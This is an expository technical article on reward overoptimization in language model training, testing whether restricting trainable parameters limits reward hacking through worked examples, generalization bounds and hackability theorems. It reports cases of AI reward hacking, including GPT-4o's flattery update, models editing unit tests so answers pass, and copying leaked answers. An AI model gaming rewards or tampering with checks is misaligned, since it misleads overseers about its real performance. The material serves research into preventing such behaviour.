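# Restricting optimization capacity as a defense against reward overoptimization

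## Overoptimization and the ways to limit what is trained

Reward overoptimization is a failure in language model training in which the score being maximized keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Nobody can write quality down as a formula, so developers train against a substitute, such as a second model's prediction of which answer people would prefer, and the substitute has flaws. Some defenses try to repair the score. Another keeps the score as it is but lets the optimizer change only a small part of the model, perhaps a few thousand of its several billion parameters, in the hope that the optimizer then can't exploit the score's flaws.

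### Training against a proxy reward

A language model can be treated as a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, that assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ for a given input $x$. The true reward is the quality that developers want, and the proxy reward is the imperfect score they maximize instead.

The usual proxy is a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number. Annotators produce preference data by marking the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher number. In the standard version, the reward model $r$ predicts that annotators will prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for a prompt $x$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

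Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With human preferences as the source of the score, the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give its objective as

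$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is estimated by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away is penalized. Developers can substitute other scorers, such as an AI judge or a program that checks a math answer.

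Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons themselves. It minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

which pushes the preferred answer's probability up, and the rejected answer's down, relative to the starting model. The proxy here is agreement with the recorded preferences.

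Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers to a prompt from the model, scores them with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights.

### A worked example of overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the effect measurable by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, whose judgments cost too much to collect at every step of training. The gold model labeled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, and could then score any policy trained against those proxies. They fitted curves to the rise and fall of the gold model's scores, and this design has become a common way to study overoptimization.

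*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has five possible answers, *a* to *e*. Answer *c* is the best, but the proxy ranks the rare answers *d* and *e* above it. The table shows how often best-of-*n* returns each answer as *n* grows. Its last two rows give the average rewards, calculated from Wahi's numbers.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | *n* = 1 | *n* = 8 | *n* = 64 | *n* = 1,024 |
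|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |
| *c* | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16% | 55.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
| *d* | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 23.9% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| *e* | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 99.4% |
| **Average proxy reward** | | | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| **Average true reward** | | | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the proxy's mistakes do little harm because answers *d* and *e* seldom appear. The top-scoring answer is usually *c*, and true reward more than doubles. With 64 draws, at least one *d* or *e* almost always appears. With 1,024, the system returns *e* nearly every time, so the proxy reward is at its maximum but the answers are worse than they were without selection. Overoptimization is the range in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large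 Language Models* (2025) introduces the term "hacking threshold" for the point where it begins.

Reward hacking is a broader term than overoptimization. It covers any case where a policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the task, even if true reward stays flat.

### The defense as a testable claim

Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to a mismatch between a very expressive policy and the score it is trained against, which compresses many human aims into one number. If it is hard to make the score capture more of those aims, one can try making the policy less expressive. This defense is based on the claim that, with fewer trainable parameters, the optimizer reaches fewer policies that exploit errors in the score.

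Papers with other aims mention versions of this idea in passing. *CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) describes training a small set of coefficients as "structural regularization" compared with training every weight. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) found that small updates sometimes beat full training on math problems, and attributed this to the "implicit regularization" of changing so few parameters. That explanation is an interpretation of test scores, though, and testing it requires measuring proxy reward and true reward separately.

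Part of the claim follows from logic alone. A policy class is the set of all policies that the trainable parameters can produce. Wahi points out that if one class contains another, the proxy's largest overestimate in the smaller class cannot exceed its largest overestimate in the bigger one. This limit applies to the worst policy in each class, which a given optimizer may never find. It also applies only when one class contains the other, as with low-rank updates of rank 1 and rank 8, where the first is a special case of the second. Neither a text prompt nor a steering vector is a special case of the other, and comparing their parameter counts does not show which allows the worse exploit.

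The rest has to come from experiments. A naive experiment would make the defense look better than it is, because a restricted run that simply learns more slowly will also show less overoptimization, having not raised the proxy reward as far. It is fairer to compare policies at equal proxy reward and check whether the restricted one has the higher true reward. Experiments also need to check whether the restriction does harm. In the five-answer example, a restriction that prevented the policy from concentrating on *e* would help, but one that prevented it from concentrating on *c* would only lower the peak.

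### How each restriction works

**Merging** starts from several models that developers have already fine-tuned from one base model, each for its own task. Subtracting the base weights from the weights of expert $i$ leaves a difference, the task vector $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}$. The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these differences:

$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i.$$

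The weights $\lambda_i$ are the merging coefficients. In the simplest version, all experts share one coefficient. Zheng and colleagues instead learn a separate coefficient for each weight tensor (a matrix or vector of weights inside the model) in each expert. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 289 tensors and five experts, this gives 1,445 coefficients. The optimizer can amplify, shrink or mix changes that earlier training produced, but it cannot add new ones. The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal, because if one already has an undesirable behavior, a large coefficient will carry it into the merged model.

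**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The LoRA rank $r$ caps the number of independent directions in which the update can act. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 8,192 at rank 1. In practice, LoRA also multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that this factor makes the best learning rate nearly the same at every rank.

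LoRA has a floor. Its matrices must be as wide as the ones they adapt, so even rank 1 comes to about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed the floor with **TinyLoRA**. The method relies on the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into output directions $U$, strengths $\Sigma$ and input directions $V$. An earlier variant, LoRA-XS, keeps the $r$ strongest directions of $W$ fixed and trains only a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ that recombines them, giving $W' = W + U \Sigma R V^{\top}$. TinyLoRA goes further and builds $R$ from random matrices $P_i$ that never change after the start:

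$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \cdots + v_u P_u.$$

Training changes only the short vector $v = (v_1, \ldots, v_u)$. Different weight matrices can share the same $v$. If all of them do and $u = 1$, the update to the entire model depends on one number. Training just 13 numbers brought Qwen2.5-7B to about 91% on a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

**Steering vectors** leave the weights alone and act on the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token of text. At layer $\ell$ the activation $h_\ell$ becomes

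$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \delta_\ell,$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is a trained vector, the same for every input and every position in the text. Sinii and colleagues train one such vector at the end of each layer by reinforcement learning.

A steering vector adds the same vector for every input, whereas what a LoRA update adds depends on the input. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can matter more than the number of trained parameters. Fixed vectors did poorly in layers near the output. Results improved when the strength of the added vector could vary from token to token, and a control with the same number of parameters but constant strength did not reproduce the gain.

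**Soft prompts** place $k$ trained vectors in front of the input, in the slots where the vectors for ordinary words would go. The model then processes the sequence $[s_1, \ldots, s_k, e(x)]$, where $e(x)$ stands for the word vectors of the real input, and the optimizer adjusts only the $s_i$. **Text prompts** fill the same slots with actual words. The policy is

$$\pi_p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid p, x),$$

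with $q$ the unchanged model and $p$ an instruction of at most $L$ tokens. Prompt optimization searches over wordings of $p$, so its count of trainable parameters is zero.

The number of trained parameters is a misleading measure for prompt optimization, which trains none. Choosing a 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens means choosing about 1,700 bits, while thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but there are still far more possible prompts than possible 13-number updates.

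The table gives typical counts for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The counts for full training and TinyLoRA come from Morris and colleagues, the counts for LoRA from Thinking Machines, and the figure of 1,445 from Zheng and colleagues. The counts for steering vectors and soft prompts follow from Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and width of 4,096.

| What the optimizer may change | Model | Trainable parameters |
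|---|---|---|
| All weights | Qwen2.5-7B | 7,615,487,488 |
| LoRA, rank 256, all layers | Llama-3.1-8B | about 700 million |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | Llama-3.1-8B | about 3 million |
| One steering vector per layer | Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 |
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | Llama-3.1-8B | 81,920 |
| Merging, one coefficient per tensor and expert | Llama-3.1-8B, five experts | 1,445 |
| TinyLoRA, one number per adapted matrix | Qwen2.5-7B | 196 |
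| TinyLoRA, numbers shared between matrices | Qwen2.5-7B | 13 |
| Merging, one coefficient per expert | any, five experts | 5 |
| TinyLoRA, one number for the whole model | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| Text prompt | any | 0 |

### Three budgets

A developer can limit three things: the number of trainable parameters, the distance that behavior moves from the starting model, and the amount of search. Arguments for the defense often conflate them.

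KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the initial policy. For best-of-*n* it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 at *n* = 8 and 5.9 at *n* = 1,024. KL is useful for tracking a single method, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods. In their experiments, KL increased far more under reinforcement learning than under best-of-*n*, both before the peak in true reward and after it. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot while barely raising KL.

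Wahi gives an example in which a policy that stays much closer to its starting point exploits a flaw in the proxy much more. The starting policy gives equal probability to three worthless answers, and the proxy wrongly gives the second one full marks. A policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.280 from the starting policy, and the proxy overestimates it by 0.15. A policy with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 has a KL divergence of only 0.013, but the proxy overestimates it by 0.40.

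Search covers the number of samples, training steps and candidate prompts, as well as the size of each step. The five-answer example varied only the number of samples. It had no trainable parameters, yet going from 8 samples to 1,024 turned a good result into a bad one. A limit on trainable parameters therefore cannot rule out overoptimization on its own. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives a related general result for families of policies in which a single adjustable number sets how strongly they favor the proxy. Under mild conditions, as that number increases, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so varying one number can produce a peak and a decline.

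The budgets also affect each other, which complicates experiments. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and found that KL from the starting model grew with LoRA rank. The runs lasted only 300 steps, used a single random seed, and did not measure overoptimization. If the pattern holds more widely, lowering the rank in an experiment also lowers the KL, and any benefit could come from either change.

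The learning rate is another confound. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full training, so running both at the same rate would put one at a disadvantage unrelated to its policy class. Morris and colleagues avoided this by tuning the learning rate separately for each update size.

### Two kinds of error in the proxy

Whether a smaller policy class helps should depend on why the proxy is wrong. Sometimes the human judgments behind it are too few or too noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, and some of its experiments simulate this disagreement by flipping a quarter of the labels. A reward model trained on such data will learn some chance patterns in the sample, which more comparisons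 would average out. This is close to ordinary overfitting, which Gao and colleagues describe as a special case of overoptimization in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is to do well beyond it.

In other cases the reward is wrong however much data there is. If annotators reliably prefer longer or more flattering answers, more comparisons will only teach the reward model that preference more precisely. If a unit test checks only a program's output, running it more often still won't check how the program produced that output. Lambert's post-training lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* uses this kind of error to distinguish overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, while an overoptimized one can still score well on them because the measurement itself is wrong.

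His main case is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users told it. Training had included a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons preferred it. OpenAI released it on April 25 and withdrew it on April 28. More such ratings would hardly have helped, since people were rating flattery highly.

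Real proxy rewards combine two kinds of error. Lambert describes a distinction made by John Schulman, one of the developers of modern RLHF, between estimation error, where the reward model overfits its training set, and approximation error, where it cannot fit the preferences perfectly. Experiments with a gold reward can include both, because their proxy models are small and learn from limited data. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments leave out any gap between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want. Flattery like GPT-4o's is an example of that gap.

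The standard statistical argument for restriction is that a model with few trainable parameters has little capacity to memorize noise in the judgments. This argument applies most directly when the policy learns from the comparisons themselves, as in DPO or the merging method of Zheng and colleagues. With a separate reward model, the noise is already in the score before the policy starts training. Restriction is less effective against a reward that is consistently wrong. "Write longer answers" and "agree with the user" are simple rules that apply to every input, so they may fit into a very small update.

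## Theory for limited data: why fewer parameters fit less noise

The statistical argument for restriction is that the best score owes less to luck when there are fewer policies to choose from. A developer might test 1,000 policies on the same 100 prompts and keep the top scorer. If each policy answers half of all possible prompts correctly, with no relation between the prompts that different policies get right, the winner will typically score about 66% on those 100 prompts but 50% on new ones. With a million such policies, the winner would score about 74% on the original prompts. This happens even when the scoring is accurate, because the developer uses the same sample to choose a policy and to measure it. Training on a fixed set of prompts does the same with far more candidates.

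### Choosing the best of many policies

Take one policy, fixed before anyone looks at the data, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $m$ independently drawn prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its measured average exceeds its long-run average by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. For $N$ policies, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, $N e^{-2mt^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

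$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample overestimates no policy's score by more than $t$, so the bound holds for whichever policy the optimizer picks. For 1,000 policies, 100 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, $t$ is about 0.22, somewhat more than the overestimate of 0.16 that luck typically produces.

Trainable parameters affect the penalty through $N$. If they take $b$ bits to store, they have at most $2^b$ settings, so $\ln N$ is at most $b \ln 2$. The penalty therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits, and ten times as many bits require about ten times as many prompts for the same guarantee.

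### The compression bound

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, carry this argument over to training in which a program checks each answer. A bound is vacuous if it is too loose to rule anything out, such as a promise that accuracy will be at least −3. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every update $h$ in the class satisfies

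$$R(h) \;\ge\; \hat{R}(h) - \Delta\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

- $h$ is an update to the base model, from a finite set fixed in advance.
- $R(h)$ is the updated model's average reward over all the prompts it might receive and all the answers it might give.
- $\hat{R}(h)$ is its average reward on $m$ training prompts, with $n$ sampled answers to each.
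- $\Delta$ is the width of the reward's range, which is 1 for a reward between 0 and 1.
- $C(h)$ is the size in bits of a compressed file from which a decoder, also fixed in advance, can rebuild $h$.
- $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

The proof modifies the simple union bound by giving updates with shorter descriptions a larger share of the failure probability, rather than giving every policy an equal share. Each extra bit halves the share, so the penalty depends on the length of the chosen update's own description. The term $2\ln C(h)$ accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the file ends.

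The other change deals with the randomness of the model's answers, which depends on the policy itself. Adding Gumbel noise to each candidate token's score and picking the highest total gives each token exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the update and noise that is independent of the update. Hoeffding's inequality can therefore be applied separately to the prompts and the noise, using half of $\delta$ for each. The noise contributes the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term, which can be made as small as desired by sampling more answers.

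In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds of this type for language model pretraining. LoRA alone had too many parameters to give a useful bound on how often the model's top guess for the next token is wrong, so they generated the LoRA matrices from a smaller set of parameters.

### A worked example

Morris and colleagues trained an update of 13 numbers at 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, on 7,500 math problems with a reward of 0 or 1. At 95% confidence, the three terms in the numerator are $208 \ln 2 = 144.2$, $2 \ln 208 = 10.7$ and $\ln 40 = 3.7$, totaling 158.5. Dividing by $2m = 15{,}000$ and taking the square root gives 0.103. This assumes many sampled answers per problem; with 64 answers per problem, the figure rises to 0.116. If the updated model scored 91% on its training problems,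 it would be guaranteed about 80% on new ones, which is above the 76% that Morris and colleagues measured before training.

Rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model trains about 3 million parameters, or 48 million bits, and the same calculation gives a penalty of 47. The resulting guarantee, that accuracy is at least −46, is useless because accuracy can't be negative. The table applies the formula to other restrictions, assuming 7,500 prompts, 16 bits per parameter and many sampled answers.

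| What the optimizer may change | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 merging coefficients | 80 | 0.07 |
| 13 TinyLoRA numbers | 208 | 0.10 |
| Text prompt of 100 tokens | about 1,700 | 0.28 |
| 196 TinyLoRA numbers | 3,136 | 0.38 |
| 1,445 merging coefficients | 23,120 | 1.03 |
| One steering vector per layer | 2.1 million | 9.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 48 million | 47 |

These figures assume that everything except the listed numbers was chosen without looking at the training prompts. For TinyLoRA, this means the base model, the fixed random matrices, the rank and the pattern of sharing between layers. A developer who tries several layouts and keeps the best must also count the bits needed to specify that choice, but these are few. Zhu and colleagues used 4 bits to specify one of ten levels of rounding.

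A base model that has already seen the prompts is a more serious problem. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that Qwen's pretraining included problems like theirs. If it included the same problems, the set of reachable policies would depend on the sample, and the guarantee would not hold. Merging has the same weakness, even with only five coefficients. If the experts were trained on the same prompts, they may already have memorized noise that is not included in the 80 bits.

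A large penalty also isn't evidence of overfitting, because the theorem limits the worst case over every update in the class. A rank-1 LoRA with a large penalty may do just as well on new prompts as on old ones. An easier check is to test a single finished policy on fresh prompts. With 4,096 of them, the penalty for a 95% guarantee is about 0.02, however many parameters were trained. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why small updates have little room to fit noise than for certifying a model.

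### Large teacher, small student

To get useful bounds, Zhu and colleagues needed updates that were both accurate and small, and training TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning did not work well enough. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. They train a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B by ordinary reinforcement learning, using LoRA at rank 64.
2. They train a TinyLoRA student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's token probabilities supply the training signal. The student has 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total.
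3. They round each of those numbers to one of five values, a step called quantization, and compress the result.

Rounding makes the files much smaller. At 16 bits each, the 3,984 numbers would take 63,744 bits, but the compressed files take between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The penalties below follow from the paper's figures and include about 0.02 for measuring accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training prompts instead of all of them.

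| Domain | Training prompts | Compressed update, bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.08 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.06 |

These agree with the reported result that the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. The guarantees also exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so the improvement can't be due to luck in the training prompts. The compressed students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) describes the same trade-off between compression and accuracy in pretraining, where the best bound comes from tuning the amount of compression.

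The theorem's penalty depends on the number of bits, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to that. All four students have the same number of trainable parameters, yet the largest file is more than twice the size of the smallest. In the programming and general knowledge students, over 80% of the parameters ended up at a single value near zero. The amount of data matters just as much. With 7,500 prompts instead of 456,285, the mathematics student's penalty would be about 0.70.

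### A small update from a large search

The penalty depends on the final update, not on the search that produced it. Zhu and colleagues distinguish "capacity used during search" from "capacity charged to the bound". In their pipeline, the teacher explores with a large update, but only the student's small update counts toward the bound. The guarantee still holds because it covers every update in the class at once, including whichever one the teacher leads to.

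For a defense against reward hacking, though, this distinction means that a small final update does not show that the search was too weak to discover an exploit. Suppose the program that checks answers has a flaw and the teacher has learned to exploit it. If the exploit takes too much information to describe within the student's update, the student's measured reward will drop. If it can be described briefly enough to fit, the student will score well, and the theorem guarantees that it will keep scoring well.

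Other experiments suggest that some exploits are very short, though Zhu and colleagues did not test a hacking teacher. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning against flawed rewards, one of which paid for copying a wrong answer leaked in the question's metadata. They then gave the model's answers and rewards to a second model, which wrote instructions for an untrained copy of the first. When they shortened such prompts in a separate step, the hacking instructions remained. A 30-token instruction to copy the leaked answer takes about 510 bits, far less than any of the four students' updates. This evidence is limited because they had told the second model to look for hacks, and because a rule that is short in English may not be short in TinyLoRA's parameters.

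Distillation can also pass on hacks that are rare in the teacher. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine given numbers into a target value, but could also edit the test that checked their work. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, occasionally cheated. Keeping only the answers that passed the test left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2% were hacks. Students trained on these examples almost never hacked at first. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Zhu and colleagues' pipeline has no reinforcement learning after distillation, so it lacks the stage that amplified hacking in Qwen2.5-7B.

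On-policy distillation can fail even when the teacher behaves well, because it turns the teacher's token probabilities into another proxy reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's preferences increasingly well while its answers degenerated. By the end, 99.4% of its answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, although the teacher almost never wrote such text. The student's accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so this outcome would have counted as an improvement under a guarantee about accuracy alone.

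### Hacking from sparse preference data

The theorem relies on a program that can score any answer the policy gives. Preference data cover only the pairs of answers that annotators have judged, and some answers appear in very few pairs. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two resulting failures. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer with few comparisons looks good by chance, and the policy moves toward it. In Type II, a good answer with few comparisons looks bad by chance, and the policy moves away from it.

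The Type I example has three possible answers. Answer 1 has a true reward of 1, and answers 2 and 3 have 0. Nearly all of the $N$ comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, and each has a $1/N$ chance of involving answer 3. The probability that answer 3 is compared exactly once is at least 37%, and the annotator picks the wrong answer in that comparison with probability 27%. Both happen with probability at least about 10%, however large $N$ is. When they do, DPO raises the probability of answer 3 as far as the policy class allows. Answer 1 ends up with a probability of 42%, while the best policy in the class would give it 58%.

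The proof gives the optimizer the correct values for the other two answers, leaving it only one number to fit, between 0 and 1. The hack still occurs. A KL limit would not help either, because the hacked policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.08, lower than the best policy's 0.12.

This is consistent with the union bound. A single bad label hardly changes how well the policy predicts new comparisons of the same kind, because those seldom involve answer 3. The harm comes when the policy produces answer 3 far more often than annotators saw it.

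The Type II example reverses the roles. The starting policy already gives the good answer a probability of 58%, and one wrong label is enough for DPO to cut that to 33%.

Whether restriction would prevent these failures depends on what the remaining parameters control. In both examples, the one number left belongs to the rarely compared answer, so having few parameters doesn't help. Suppose instead that 1,000 rare answers are all worse than a common one by the same margin, and each is compared with it once. A policy with a separate number for each rare answer would overrate about 270 of them. A policy with one shared number would fit the overall result, 730 losses to 270 wins, and correctly rank them all below the common one. One bad label also couldn't make this policy demote a single good answer, but the policy couldn't learn that a particular rare answer was excellent. Restriction can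 reduce both types of hacking when it forces many noisy judgments to share a parameter, but it also makes the policy ignore real differences between the answers.

The benefit of restricting the policy depends largely on where the noise enters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, analyze a similar case with a separate reward model, in which one pair has 1,000 comparisons and another has only one. If that single label is wrong, the fitted reward model scores the bad answer higher by an unlimited margin. Shrinking the policy's update afterward does not correct the reward model, and helps only if it makes the bad answer harder to reach. Rashidinejad and Tian address the problem by giving less weight to labels on rarely compared answers. Their guarantee for part of that method contains one factor for the size of the class of reward functions and another for how well the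 data cover good policies. A smaller class reduces the size factor and can also reduce the coverage factor, because coverage is measured relative to the class.

### Measured reward and true reward

The gap between a policy's score in training and its true quality has two parts:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{proxy}}(h) - R_{\text{true}}(h) = \left[\hat{R}_{\text{proxy}}(h) - R_{\text{proxy}}(h)\right] + \left[R_{\text{proxy}}(h) - R_{\text{true}}(h)\right].$$

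The theorem limits the difference between the measured proxy reward and its long-run average. The difference between that average and the true reward comes from misspecifying the reward, and more prompts or a smaller file won't necessarily reduce it. A developer who could measure true reward on the training prompts could apply the theorem to that instead, since the theorem also holds for rewards that weren't used in training. Usually, though, developers can measure only the proxy. In Khalifa and colleagues' environment, a policy that replaced every test with one that always passes would earn a proxy reward of 1 on every training prompt. If 13 numbers were enough to encode that behavior, then with 7,500 prompts the theorem would guarantee a proxy reward of about 0.90 on new ones, even if the policy never solved a problem.

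## Theory for a wrong reward: when a smaller policy class excludes the exploit

If a reward model gives higher scores to flattery, more training prompts will reduce sampling error, but flattery will still raise the score. A smaller policy class can help only if it excludes the policies that flatter, and the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to whether it does.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

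Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The rewards are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\hat{J}(\pi) < \hat{J}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi').$$

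Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable on that set, so raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot's only choice is whether or not to clean each room. This restriction allows only eight policies, and the proxy reverses none of the owner's preferences among them.

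The result changes if the robot can act at random, because the proxy then ranks a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. On such a set, two rewards are always hackable unless one of them is constant or they rank all the policies identically. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, which holds for a language model with a maximum answer length. It still applies if one keeps only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic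 policies. A small KL limit around a typical starting policy also leaves an open subset, so limiting distance from that policy can't make a flawed proxy unhackable in this strict sense.

For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies identically to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which restates both theorems, adds a condition missing from the original, that the policies must not all lie on a single straight line. The finite result guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the proxy a developer has may not be one.

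### Families with few continuous parameters

Neither theorem covers a policy family with a few continuous parameters. Such a family has infinitely many members, but it contains no open subset because so few parameters can't adjust every action probability independently. Skalse and colleagues give two infinite policy sets without open subsets, and a proxy that is unhackable on one is hackable on the other.

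The open-set theorem doesn't cover full training either. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion ordered pairs, so a model with 8 billion weights has too few to independently set even the probability of each token given the one before it. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish full training from small updates.

An example with one parameter shows what can happen instead. Suppose a model has three possible answers:

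- a plain answer, with true reward 0, proxy reward 0 and a starting probability of 90%;
- a good answer, with true reward 1, proxy reward 0.8 and a starting probability of 9%;
- an exploit, with true reward 0, proxy reward 1 and a starting probability of 1%.

Training changes a single number $u$, which starts at 1. The table compares three families that differ only in what $u$ does. The weights give the relative probabilities of the plain answer, the good answer and the exploit.

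| What $u$ raises | Weights | Proxy reward at $u$ = 1, 10, 100 | True reward at $u$ = 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer only | 90 : 9$u$ : 1 | 0.08, 0.40, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.50, 0.91 |
| Exploit only | 90 : 9 : $u$ | 0.08, 0.16, 0.54 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.05 |
| Both, the exploit faster | 90 : 9$u$ : $u^2$ | 0.08, 0.61, 0.98 | 0.09, 0.32, 0.08 |

All three families have one parameter, and the proxy rises throughout each of them. True reward also rises throughout when $u$ raises only the good answer, but it falls from the first step when $u$ raises only the exploit. In both cases the policies lie on a straight line, because the probabilities of the other two answers keep a fixed ratio. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two rewards must rank the policies on a straight line in either the same order or opposite orders, unless one of the rewards is constant.

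When $u$ raises both answers, the path bends, and true reward peaks at $u \approx 9.5$ before falling. Stopping at $u = 9$ would leave a set of policies with no hackable pair. This limits how far the parameter moves, not the number of parameters.

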